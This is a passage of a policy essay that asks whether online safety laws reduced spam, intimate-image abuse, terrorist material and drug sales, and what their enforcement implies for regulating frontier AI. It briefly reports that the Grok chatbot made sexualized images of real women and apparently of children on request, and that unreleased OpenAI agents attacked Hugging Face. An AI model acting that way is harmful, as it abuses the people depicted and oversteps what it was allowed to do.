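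Kaspersky mainly credited filters for the decline in spam up to 2012, along with digital signatures that let an email provider check which domain a message came from. Cheap legal advertising also helped. Kaspersky estimated that an advertiser using spam paid at least $4.45 for each person who clicked, compared with 10 cents on Facebook. A shop selling real handbags therefore had little reason to keep sending spam, though a seller of fake ones might still need to.

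Police and private investigators also had some success, but it often didn't last. In November 2008 internet providers cut off McColo, a hosting company whose customers controlled networks of hijacked computers that sent most of the world's spam. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) reported that spam had returned to its old level after four months.

Shutting down another such network, Rustock, may have reduced spam for longer. Microsoft and American law enforcement closed it in March 2011, after Microsoft got a court order to seize its servers. Silicon UK reported that global spam fell from 52 billion emails a day to 33 billion within a week, but that other networks then sent more, so the total for March was only about 2 percent lower. A year later, according to CircleID's *Spam levels still lower a year after Rustock* (2012), volumes had fallen from about 150 billion emails a day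 before the shutdown to 94 billion. Rustock had sent about 30 billion of the 150 billion, so something else must account for the rest of the 56 billion fall. The two starting figures come from different security companies and differ by almost a factor of three, so both are uncertain.

Prosecution may deter spammers if the penalties are serious. *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2015) extended the analysis to 5.5 million messages up to 2013. Months with more ongoing trials and more convictions tended to precede months with less spam. Longer detention was also associated with less spam, but fines made no difference. News reports of spammers being detained were associated with more spam, perhaps because the spammers were soon free again. These are correlations and could have other causes, but the result about fines is plausible because many spammers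 earn enough to treat a fine as a business expense.

The most effective recent rule against spam came from a company, Google. It announced in October 2023 that anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses would have to authenticate them. SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that an earlier, weaker version of the requirement had cut unauthenticated messages to Gmail users by 75 percent. Google can block all messages to Gmail users from a sender who doesn't comply, while the FTC will probably never contact a sender who ignores its rules.

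Google also said it blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day, more than 99.9 percent of the total. At that rate, up to 15 million a day could still get through, and some are dangerous. In the last quarter of 2025, APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Reports* counted 853,244 phishing attacks, in which criminals impersonate a bank or another trusted organization.

Much of the fraud now begins outside email. Of the people who told the FTC in 2025 that they had lost money to fraud, 28 percent first met the fraudster on social media and 10 percent by email. ABC15's *Social media scams cost Americans $2.1 billion in 2025, FTC data show* reports that losses to social media scams had grown eightfold since 2020.

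Suleyman's 2023 claim about email spam was right and still is. Most of the credit belongs to email providers, who would have lost customers if they had let inboxes fill with junk. The law helped a bit. It let Microsoft seize servers, and Section 230, the 1996 provision better known for shielding online platforms from most liability for what users post, protects providers that block messages in good faith. The CAN-SPAM Act itself passed easily and changed very little.

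### Intimate images

"Revenge porn" is the popular name for publishing sexual images of people without their consent. Many researchers prefer "intimate-image abuse" because the culprit is often a stranger or a blackmailer who isn't seeking revenge.

Governments and companies both acted against intimate-image abuse in the decade before Suleyman spoke. Very few American states had a specific law against it in 2012. By September 2023, 48 did, and South Carolina became the last to pass one in 2025. England and Wales made it a crime in 2015. That year, Reddit and Twitter also banned intimate images posted without consent, and Google began removing them from search results when victims asked.

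In December 2021 a British charity and Meta launched StopNCII, which lets victims act before an image spreads. Software on the victim's phone turns the image into a hash, a short string of characters that identifies it. The image never leaves the phone. Participating platforms compare the hash with those of uploaded images and can block a match. This works well for known images on participating sites, but it does nothing on a site that makes money from publishing stolen pictures.

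It is hard to tell whether fewer people became victims. In a 2016 survey by the research institute Data & Society, 2 percent of American internet users reported that someone had posted an intimate image of them without permission. In a survey of ten countries published in 2025, more than a fifth of adults reported some form of image-based sexual abuse. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second survey also counted threats and images taken without consent. American states passed their laws in different years, which would allow a good before-and-after comparison if anyone had counted victims in each state consistently.

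The British helpline for victims of intimate-image abuse received about 8,900 reports in 2022, 18,400 in 2023 and 22,300 in 2024. The increase probably came partly from more people knowing about the helpline and partly from a wave of blackmail by organized gangs. Even so, the figures make it harder to argue that the problem was getting better in 2023.

The criminal law was also a weak deterrent. Police forces in England and Wales gave the charity Refuge records of nearly 14,000 intimate-image offences reported between January 2019 and July 2022, only 4 percent of which had led to a charge or summons. Victims often cannot prove who first posted an image, and prosecutors had to show that the culprit intended to cause distress until Parliament dropped that requirement in 2023.

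AI then made the problem much larger, because abusers no longer needed a real intimate image. Researchers counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019 and 95,820 in 2023, nearly all of them pornographic. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, found that 34 services for making fake nude pictures had 24 million visitors in September 2023, the month Suleyman gave his interview. By 2025, one in 17 young Americans surveyed by the child-safety group Thorn said someone had made a fake nude image of them.

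The Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 13 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Better detection can't plausibly explain much of an increase that large.

#### Grok

Most of these images came from obscure websites and apps until late December 2025. Users of X then discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of real women on request. Someone could reply to a woman's holiday picture and ask Grok to put her in a transparent bikini, and the result would appear publicly under her post.

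The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. The center isn't a neutral observer, since X had sued it over its research, but it used a reasonable method, checking a random sample of 20,000 images and scaling up the result.

X began allowing only paying users to generate images in replies on January 9, 2026. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on January 12. California's attorney general announced an investigation on January 14, and X announced the same day that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

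This is modest evidence in favor of regulation. xAI alone had built the tool and published its output, so governments knew whom to threaten, and the company changed the product within about three weeks. Public disgust and nervous advertisers probably also contributed. But it would have been much better if xAI had tested for such an obvious misuse beforehand, which no American law required.

#### The Take It Down Act

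Congress had already passed a law on these images, the Take It Down Act. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the senators now working on a bill about catastrophic AI risks, introduced it. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child.

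Platforms must also remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC can seek penalties from platforms that fail to comply. Free-speech groups worry that platforms will delete lawful pictures to be safe, since the act gives the person who posted an image no way to object.

The removal duty did not begin until May 19, 2026, too late for the Grok scandal, and would have covered only part of the problem anyway. The act defines an intimate image mainly by nudity or sexual conduct, so a fake picture of a woman in a bikini generally falls outside it. The duty also applies only after someone complains. The center estimated that Grok was making about 190 sexualized images a minute, and many of the women would not have known about the images of them within 48 hours.

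Suleyman's claim was at best half true in 2023. Victims who found a real image of themselves on a large platform had a much better chance of getting it removed than in 2015, thanks to both the platforms and the law, but the abuse was probably not becoming rarer. The claim is false now because AI has made these images so easy to produce. The removal duty may help as victims learn to use it, but the number of removals alone will not show whether it does.

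### Terrorist material

Suleyman had a better case on terrorist material, at least for the large platforms. In late 2014 supporters of Islamic State ran at least 46,000 Twitter accounts, by one careful estimate, and posted execution videos that users could easily come across by accident. Twitter suspended more than a million accounts for promoting terrorism between 2015 and 2017. Researchers who examined the site in 2017 found that it removed Islamic State accounts quickly but those of other jihadist groups much more slowly, which suggests that the suspensions made a difference.

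Companies largely acted against terrorist material before any law required it. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes of known terrorist images and videos, which works like StopNCII. If one company identifies a beheading video, the others can block copies without finding it themselves.

Matching software depends on someone having seen the file before. In March 2019 a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, livestreamed his murder of worshippers at two mosques. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours and blocked 1.2 million of them during upload, so about 300,000 got onto the site before being removed. People had edited the video in hundreds of ways, partly to get past the software.

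The European Union's regulation on terrorist content has applied since June 2022. A national authority can order a platform to remove an item within one hour, and a platform that persistently fails to comply can be fined up to 4 percent of its worldwide revenue. Authorities had issued only 349 orders by the end of 2023, whereas companies remove millions of items on their own. But companies may remove more because an order could follow, and European governments had threatened legislation for years before they passed it.

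The worst material had also moved to smaller platforms and messaging apps. Telegram, which offers public channels as well as private chats, did relatively little about it in 2023. A few weeks after Suleyman's interview, Hamas used Telegram to distribute videos of its attack on Israel, and the audience of its armed wing's channel roughly tripled. PBS's *The Accelerationists' App* (2024) described Telegram as the "center of gravity" for a new kind of American domestic terrorist. Accelerationists are extremists, many of them neo-Nazis, who hope to make society collapse through violence.

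Criminal law had some effect on Telegram itself. French police arrested its founder, Pavel Durov, in August 2024, and American prosecutors charged two leaders of a neo-Nazi network on the app the next month. *Neo-Nazi accelerationists seek new digital refuge amid looming Telegram crackdown* (Ayad, 2024) reported that members then began moving to another encrypted platform. The move inconvenienced them and probably reduced their audience, but it also made them harder to monitor.

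In November 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced that investigators had flagged about 5,400 links to jihadist material and 1,100 to violent far-right material on and around gaming platforms. Like removal counts, these figures don't measure how much material was missed, but they do show that a determined searcher could find thousands of items.

#### Germany's NetzDG

The best evidence that a law on online content can reduce harm comes from Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, which covers illegal posts, including hate speech and some terrorist propaganda. From January 2018, social media companies with more than two million users in Germany faced fines of up to €50 million if they systematically failed to remove such posts promptly.

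In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) studied hate on Twitter and offline. They collected tweets containing the German word for "refugee" and scored them with software that estimates how offensive a reader would find them. They compared the users whose tweets had been most toxic before the law with everyone else. If something unrelated had calmed the whole debate, both groups should have changed by about the same amount.

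Toxicity among the worst users fell by 19 percent of the average level, relative to the other users. The study's example of a change about that large is the gap between "refugee scum must be removed from Germany", which the software scores at 0.92, and "these refugees should get out of Germany", which it scores at 0.84. Among followers of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), the fall was only 5 percent. Part of the measured fall comes from deletion itself, because the researchers could see only tweets that Twitter had not deleted.

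To study violence, they compared towns with more and fewer AfD followers on Facebook, relative to population. If online hatred contributed to attacks on refugees, the law should have reduced attacks more in towns with more followers. Before it passed, attacks had followed similar trends in both groups. Afterwards, attacks fell by 1 percent for each standard deviation of additional AfD followers. A standard deviation measures how much towns typically differ, so a town with far more followers than average might have had 2 or 3 percent fewer attacks than it otherwise would.

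The reduction was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one. The researchers also found no sign that social media users had come to like refugees more. Both findings fit their explanation that the law made it harder to organize an attack online.

Their other estimate is much bigger. They blended data from 21 other countries to match Germany's record of hate crimes before the law. After the law, Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes of all kinds a year than the blend. This method can detect an effect on the whole country, which a comparison between German towns would miss. But it depends on one country, and on police forces that record hate crimes in very different ways. The town comparison is more convincing, and it shows a real but small effect.

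Jiménez Durán and colleagues estimate that the platforms covered by the law had about 8 percent more users than they would have had without it, although some critics had feared it would drive people away. *Germany's NetzDG* found that the law had not provoked mass requests for takedowns. Some far-right users did move to other platforms, and ISD (2024), a research group that studies extremism, examined which ones they used to avoid the law.

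In 2023, it was fairly difficult to stumble on terrorist material on the biggest platforms, but easy to find it on Telegram by looking for it. This is still roughly true, though people looking for it may now find it on a different app. Companies were mostly responsible for making it harder to stumble on, under pressure from governments. The German study suggests that the threat of large fines can improve on companies' voluntary efforts.

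### Drugs and weapons

Suleyman's claim about drugs was wrong when he made it. Confino noted at the time that bans on online drug sales had not eliminated the trade, which understates how much of it remained.

People can reach dark web sites only with software that hides who and where they are. Silk Road, the first large drug market there, opened in 2011 and took payment in bitcoin. The FBI closed it in October 2013, and Silk Road 2.0 opened about a month later. By 2017 the largest market, AlphaBay, had more than 250,000 listings for drugs and toxic chemicals, many times the number Silk Road ever had.

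When police closed AlphaBay that July, Dutch police had already secretly taken over Hansa, a rival market. Many of AlphaBay's customers moved to Hansa, where the police recorded their messages and delivery addresses for several weeks before closing it as well. Researchers found that the operation disrupted sellers more than earlier closures had, because sellers could no longer trust their old identities or the next market. After a round of closures in 2014, sales had recovered within about two months.

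Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that dark-web markets took in $3.1 billion in 2021 and $1.5 billion in 2022, the year German police closed Hydra, the largest market. By 2024 the figure had risen to about $2 billion. In June 2025 police in several countries closed Archetyp, which had more than 600,000 users. Each closure took a lot of skilled work, and new markets keep appearing because the profits are high and the software is easy to copy.

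Those estimates also miss sales arranged on ordinary apps and paid for in cash. A 2019 British survey found that about a quarter of people aged 16 to 24 had seen drugs advertised on social media. In 2021 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, set up Instagram accounts for fictional teenagers and found that they could reach a drug dealer's account in two clicks. In 2022 the US Drug Enforcement Administration linked 129 of 390 drug-poisoning investigations directly to social media. Dealers typically advertise publicly with emojis or slang, then move the conversation to an encrypted messaging app. Platforms remove many of these accounts, but dealers can open new ones within minutes.

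Suleyman was closer to the truth about guns. Agents from the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tried 72 times to buy a gun from private sellers on ordinary websites while posing as people barred by law from owning one, and failed every time. On the dark web they succeeded in two of seven attempts, buying a rifle and a submachine gun. RAND, a research organization, estimated in 2017 that dark-web markets sold only about 136 firearms a month.

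Internet regulation explains little of this. Many of the sellers refused because they would not ship a gun or because the buyer admitted being barred from owning one, and both reasons come from ordinary gun law. A gun is also bulky and easy to spot on an X-ray, while an envelope can hold hundreds of doses of fentanyl.

Buyers who wanted to avoid a background check could more easily order a kit and finish the gun at home. American police recovered and reported 1,629 suspected homemade guns in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023, though some of that rise came from officers learning to recognize them. In 2022 the federal government began requiring serial numbers and background checks for many of these kits, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule in March 2025. The rule applies to the companies that make and sell the kits, so it is easier to enforce than a ban on advertisements. But a buyer with a 3D printer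 can now make many of the same parts without ordering anything.

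## Whether online safety laws have been enforced, and what that implies for AI

When Suleyman cited the internet as a success story, Heaven objected that online rules do not hold the largest companies to account and Section 230 shields them. That was a fair description of American law in 2023, and it mostly still is. But regulators in the European Union, Britain and Australia have since begun to enforce laws that put duties directly on platforms. Their record is a better guide to AI regulation than Section 230, which imposes no duties.

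### How Section 230 works

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 to undo the effect of two court decisions, which had left a service that tried to clean up its forums worse off than one that did nothing. CompuServe, an early online service, did not screen what it carried, and in 1991 a court treated it like a bookstore, which isn't responsible for a libel it doesn't know about. Its rival Prodigy deleted offensive posts to attract families. In 1995 another court decided that this made Prodigy a publisher, so a brokerage could sue it over a user's post.

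Section 230 protects both kinds of service. Suppose a customer falsely writes on a review site that a plumber stole her jewelry. The plumber can sue the customer but not the site, even if he complained and the site left the review up. If the site deletes the review in good faith, the customer can't successfully sue it either. The protection does not cover federal crimes, copyright, or material that the company helps to create. Some courts have allowed lawsuits over a product's design. In 2021, for example, an appeals court let parents sue Snap over a camera filter that displayed the user's speed, which they said had encouraged the driver to speed before a fatal crash.

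Defenders of Section 230 think it succeeded because it let people build sites like Wikipedia and Yelp without checking every sentence that strangers wrote. It probably helps small sites most, since a site can get a hopeless case dismissed early instead of paying lawyers for years. Defenders also say that without it, a cautious site would delete anything that drew a complaint.

In 2018 Congress removed legal protection for sites that facilitate sex trafficking. Craigslist closed its personal ads within days, including ads from people who were only looking for a date. By March 2021, federal prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offense once. They had already shut down Backpage, the site Congress was most worried about, before the president signed the law.

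Heaven and the defenders use different standards. A law can help an industry grow and also leave the people that industry harms with nobody to sue. Congress has not settled which matters more, and the parties want opposite changes. According to CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, Democrats' proposals would probably lead platforms to remove more content, while Republicans who suspect a liberal bias want to limit the protection platforms have when they remove it.

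### Three laws and their first penalties

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers platforms of every size but is strictest for those that at least a tenth of the EU's population uses each month. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) explains that these platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, reduce them, pay for independent audits and give researchers data. Britain's Online Safety Act requires sites to tackle illegal material and keep children away from pornography and some other content. Australia's narrower law has, since December 2025, required certain platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts.

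| | EU Digital Services Act | UK Online Safety Act | Australia's under-16 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First formal proposal | December 2020 | April 2019 | November 2024 |
| Main duties began | August 2023, for the largest platforms | March 2025 | December 2025 |
| First fine | December 2025 | October 2025 | None; no case filed by late October 2026 |
| Fines | Include €120 million on X and €550 million on AliExpress | 31 fines on 11 providers, more than £7 million in total | None |
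| Maximum fine | 6 percent of worldwide turnover | 10 percent of worldwide revenue, or £18 million if that is more | A$109.2 million |

The EU took five years to go from a proposal to a fine, and Britain took six and a half. Australia's parliament passed its bill within about a week of receiving it, but enforcement has been slow.

### Europe

The Commission's first fine, against X, was for misleading users with its blue check marks, keeping a poor archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers who wanted public data. None of these concerned what users were allowed to say. X has challenged the decision in court. In July 2026, the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products. *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the largest penalty under the act so far. It was less than half a percent of the annual sales of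 AliExpress's owner, Alibaba.

The case about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram is probably more typical. The Commission opened it in April 2024 and announced a preliminary finding against Meta 31 months later, on December 3, 2026. Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that millions of scam ads had been shown billions of times in the EU, some with AI-made images of public figures recommending an investment. Meta had listed the problem in each of its first four annual risk assessments, and the risk had stayed largely the same. Meta can still reply before the Commission makes a final decision.

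Meta had a financial reason to move slowly. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that about a tenth of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods, an estimate Meta called rough and too broad. In the documents, Meta estimated possible fines at up to $1 billion, but the scam ads with the highest legal risk alone brought in $3.5 billion every six months, so it could pay the fine and still profit.

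The act has changed platforms' conduct more through negotiation than through fines. A platform can avoid a fine by making binding promises. Meta did so in November 2026, when it agreed to make its complaints systems easier to use, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target people by their membership in sensitive groups after the Commission only asked about it.

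The fastest result came in April 2024. TikTok had launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people with points for watching videos, and the Commission worried that it would be addictive, especially for children. The Commission threatened to suspend the rewards while it investigated. TikTok suspended them itself two days later, and that August it made a binding promise to withdraw them from the EU. The Commission could move this quickly because the act lets it order a temporary stop before proving a breach.

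The DSA, which American critics call a censorship law, pushes platforms to remove illegal posts but also gives users a right to appeal deletions. The Commission has reported that users challenged about 165 million decisions from 2024 onward and that platforms reversed around 30 percent of them. Many of the reversals presumably restored lawful posts.

### Britain

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has collected very little of the money it has fined companies. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from the head of Ofcom's online safety work to a parliamentary committee, reports that only two of the 11 fined providers had paid by October 6. Their payments came to £135,000, less than 2 percent of the total amount fined.

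Griffiths explains that Ofcom started with small, risky services, most of them abroad. If a company has property in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. If it doesn't, Ofcom has to find its owners and assets, and then hope that a foreign court will recognize the British judgment. Some providers have deliberately registered in places that require them to disclose very little. Griffiths predicts that large companies will pay more reliably.

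An unpaid fine can still have an effect. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) relays, from a hostile political blog, testimony by Ofcom's chief executive that four of the sites Ofcom had fined had blocked British visitors and three were running exactly as before. Blocking British visitors largely removes the danger to them, though a site can lift the block at any time. Once a site has blocked them, Ofcom can't ask a court to cut off its British income or access just because it hasn't paid the fine. Griffiths suggests that Parliament change this.

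Other sites complied. Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £730,000 in September, and the site brought in age checks. Many of the biggest pornography sites had introduced them when the duty began in July 2025, and Ofcom reported that visits to such sites then fell by almost a third in three months. Part of that fall came from users evading the checks with virtual private networks (VPNs), which make them appear to be in another country. By Ofcom's figures, the number of daily VPN users in Britain rose from about 650,000 to more than 1.4 million, then dropped back to about 900,000 by November. Most of the remaining users may well be adults who don't want to share their ID with strangers.

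They have some reason to worry. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had accessed the identity documents of about 70,000 users through a contractor that handled age-related appeals.

The law has also restricted some speech that Parliament did not set out to restrict. In the first days of the age checks, the BBC found that X and Reddit were hiding posts about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine from users who had not proved their age. The act covers more than 100,000 services, and some volunteers who ran small forums, including one for hamster owners, closed them instead of working out what it required. Large platforms can hire compliance departments, but small forums face the same fixed-cost problem that Sacks raises about AI.

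### Australia

Australia has the best evidence of the three because its regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed children just before the rule took effect and again about three months later. The regulator's *Early days, early insights* (2026) found that the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell by about a fifth, from 52.4 to 42.1 percent. But the share who had used one of these platforms in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). Children can watch many videos without logging in, or use a relative's account.

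An independent study in the *British Medical Journal* had similar findings. Researchers led by the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents, and more than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Between 15 and 19 percent of the adolescents reported using a fake account.

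The number of accounts removed makes enforcement look much more successful. AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026) reports a government figure of more than 5 million. Australia has only about 2 million children aged 10 to 15, so many of these accounts were probably duplicates or no longer in use.

Of the children who still had an account, 50.2 percent told the eSafety Commissioner that the platform had not asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2 percent said it had guessed their age wrong. Claiming to be 16 or older was also common, at 37.1 percent, but few had used a VPN. The rule's weak effect in the first three months is therefore mainly evidence that platforms complied poorly, and doesn't show that a well-enforced rule would fail.

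Meta objects that platforms' approaches are inconsistent, and wants phones or app stores to check ages once for everyone. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta had removed access to more than 750,000 accounts and that the government expected the regulator to take Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to court. To win, the regulator has to show that a platform did not take reasonable steps, and finding children on it is not enough. The companies hold most of the evidence, so in June 2026 the government announced powers to demand documents from platforms, app stores and age-checking firms. It also announced that it would double the maximum fine.

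The survey also found side effects. Children used messaging apps and online games more often. The share of parents who did not know their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3 to 33.3 percent, perhaps because some children had begun to hide it. But fewer children thought those without social media were missing out, which could matter more over several years than the number of accounts.

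The rule may not survive in its present form. In November 2026 the High Court heard two challenges to it, from Reddit and from the Digital Freedom Project, a rights group. McGuirk reports in *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) that both rely on the freedom of political communication implied by Australia's constitution. Reddit's lawyer called the rule a "profound restriction on political debate", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026).

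### Did governments wait too long?

Many politicians conclude from this that governments left social media alone until it was too big to change, and should not repeat the mistake with AI. Carozza and Nossel (2025), who sit on the Oversight Board that Meta created to review its decisions about posts, address a version of this argument mainly to companies in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations*. They argue that social media companies took safety seriously only after scandals forced them to, and that AI companies risk repeating those mistakes with worse consequences. They point out that OpenAI's content guidelines were little more than 1,000 words long, while Meta's rules for social media fill about 80 pages.

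The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, rejects the comparison. ITIF's *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* gives three main reasons. First, people disagree about what a better internet would look like, since some want platforms to delete more and others less. Second, even when they share a goal, they disagree about the means, which is why Congress still has no general privacy law. Third, rules often have unintended effects. ITIF concludes that legislators could not have written good rules 20 years ago, when they knew less than they do now, and that they can't predict AI any better.

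Governments were late to regulate online safety. *Online Safety Regulations Around The World* (Olaizola Rosenblat, Agrawal and Yap, 2025) compares 26 online safety laws in democracies, and by its dates all but three came in 2018 or later. Facebook had reached a billion users in 2012. The scam ads suggest that this delay made rules harder to impose. A rule requiring Facebook to check who its advertisers were would have met little resistance when the company had few of them, but by 2024 it threatened billions of dollars in revenue. Australia likewise had to take accounts away from children who already had them and whose friends were all on the same platforms.

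But Congress did act early, twice, and the results give ITIF's position some support. Section 230 became law before Google existed, and three decades later Congress has barely changed it. The other law, from 1998, required websites to get a parent's permission before collecting personal data from a child under 13. A site for the general public had to comply only if its operator actually knew that a user was that young. So sites asked for a date of birth and accepted the answer without checking it, and millions of children lied. Many Australian children keep their accounts today by giving a false age.

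Early rules can last a long time, including the bad parts. The flaw in the 1998 law did not come from a failure to foresee TikTok, though. Legislators gave companies a reason not to find out something inconvenient, and they could have noticed that at the time. (Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection to AI rules that apply only once a developer discovers a danger is the same point.)

ITIF's argument about disagreement is strong against rules on speech and much weaker elsewhere. Hardly anyone defends scam ads, and people who disagree about hate speech can agree that researchers should be able to see how much of it there is. Olaizola Rosenblat and colleagues similarly recommend that governments order the removal only of clearly illegal material, and otherwise require companies to disclose information that outside auditors and researchers can check.

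Unintended effects appeared in both Britain and Australia, as ITIF would predict. But Australians know about theirs because the regulator measured children's habits before the rule began and published unflattering results. Legislators who are unsure what a rule will do can take the same approach. Before new duties for AI developers begin, they could record how often developers' models cause serious incidents and how long developers take to report them.

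Overall, the evidence favors acting early to secure access to information and powers to stop obvious dangers, and moving more slowly on detailed rules about what products may do. Waiting would have been reasonable if regulators had used the time to learn about the platforms, but mostly they couldn't, because no law entitled them to the data.

### What carries over to frontier AI

Slow penalties would be a bigger problem for AI. If an AI regulator took 31 months to reach a preliminary finding, as the Commission did with Meta, Fenwick would probably have replaced the offending model several times by then. Small penalties would also have little effect. With the $40 billion annual revenue imagined earlier, Fenwick would earn enough to cover California's maximum fine of $1 million in about 13 minutes.

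The TikTok case suggests that letting regulators order a temporary stop is a better approach, because it can get a response in days while the argument about fines goes on for years. Amodei's November plan includes a power to block models, and Griffiths wants Ofcom to be able to order urgent interim action, with limits and safeguards. Such powers need a quick appeal process, because officials will sometimes stop a product that turns out to be safe.

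AI regulators would also have to enforce rules against foreign companies, but Ofcom had the most trouble with small sites that had nothing in Britain to seize. The leading American AI developers have customers, offices and bank accounts in most rich countries, so they would find it hard to defy a fine as 4chan, an American message board, has defied Ofcom's. But the American government may be less cooperative. Tsai quotes a lawyer for 4chan on two bills in Congress that would let Americans sue foreign regulators in American courts for trying to enforce such laws against them.

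Online regulators also depend heavily on what companies tell them. The Commission's case against Meta relies partly on Meta's own risk assessments. In October 2026, Ofcom received the first of the quarterly reports that X compiles on how it deals with suspected hate and terrorist posts (Ofcom 2026). An AI regulator would depend on developers even more, because outsiders can at least look at Facebook but can't see a model that a developer uses only internally.

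Asking companies to volunteer the information is unlikely to be enough. According to CSIS, many companies joined a US government program for sharing warnings about cyberattacks, but few contributed anything useful. CSIS compares this with a more successful aviation program, in which airlines send safety data to Mitre, a nonprofit research organization. Mitre circulates the data without names, so an airline does not have to admit problems to its regulator or competitors. AI developers could report near misses the same way. For serious incidents, a regulator would still need embedded evaluators or legal powers like the ones Australia had to add later.

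### What does not carry over

There are so few frontier AI developers that a regulator could watch them all, whereas Ofcom has to choose between giant platforms and small, dangerous forums. Small hobby sites, such as a hamster forum, would not have to read the AI law.

An AI regulator could also avoid most of the arguments about speech that have divided Congress and sent Australia's law to the High Court. It can test whether a model helps a beginner grow a virus, or breaks into other computers, without deciding which users' opinions are acceptable. This advantage would disappear if legislators added rules about political bias or misinformation. CSIS warned in 2023 that regulating content would probably destroy any bipartisan agreement on AI.

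Section 230 will probably matter less for AI. Carozza and Nossel report that legal experts largely agree it will not protect chatbots, since the company's own model writes the answer. Character.AI tried another defense when a mother sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment protected what the chatbot wrote. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept this argument at that stage, and the parties later settled, so no higher court has decided the question. Even if a court accepted the defense for conversation, it would be hard to apply to an agent that had broken into a company's network.

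The EU has started to apply its online safety law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), to AI. Peers notes that in August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines, so OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses to European users. But the DSA covers services that companies offer to the public, so it would not have applied to the unreleased OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

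## Whether regulators can keep up with fast-changing models

In June 2026, Amodei worried that governments' first steps on AI were at least a year behind the technology. Developers can release several models in that time. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, followed by GPT-5.2 after 29 days and GPT-5.3-Codex after another 56. For each model, a regulator has to work out whether the law covers it, learn what the developer is doing with it, test it, and penalize the developer if something is wrong, preferably before a newer model replaces it.

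Suppose Fenwick, the imaginary developer from earlier, has trained a model called Jackdaw using 8 × 10^25 operations. Fenwick's engineers start using Jackdaw on March 1, and the company plans to sell it from mid-May.

### Does the law cover it?

Jackdaw is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations, so Fenwick has to assess and reduce the model's risks there. But it is below California's threshold of 10^26, so Fenwick can release it without publishing a safety report under SB 53, even if it is better at hacking than older models above that threshold.

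This could easily happen, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate has continued, an ability that once took 10^26 operations takes this many after t months:

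10^26 × (1/2)^(t/8)

President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023. By December 2026, 38 months later, the formula suggests that matching the performance of a model trained at that threshold would take about 4 × 10^24 operations, 27 times fewer and below even the European threshold. The estimate is rough because the halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, which would mean a 7-fold to 190-fold fall. It is also based on how well models predict text, not how dangerous they are. But even a 7-fold fall would put such a model well under California's threshold.

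Developers have also moved computing power to later stages. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the standard view when thresholds first appeared was that about 99 percent of training computing power went into teaching a model to predict text. By 2025, observers thought 10 to 20 percent went into later training, such as rewarding the model for solving problems. Neither threshold counts the computing power a developer uses to run the finished model.

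That can be an enormous amount. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as assumed earlier, then 100,000 chips running Jackdaw for 30 days (2.6 million seconds) do:

100,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 10^26 operations

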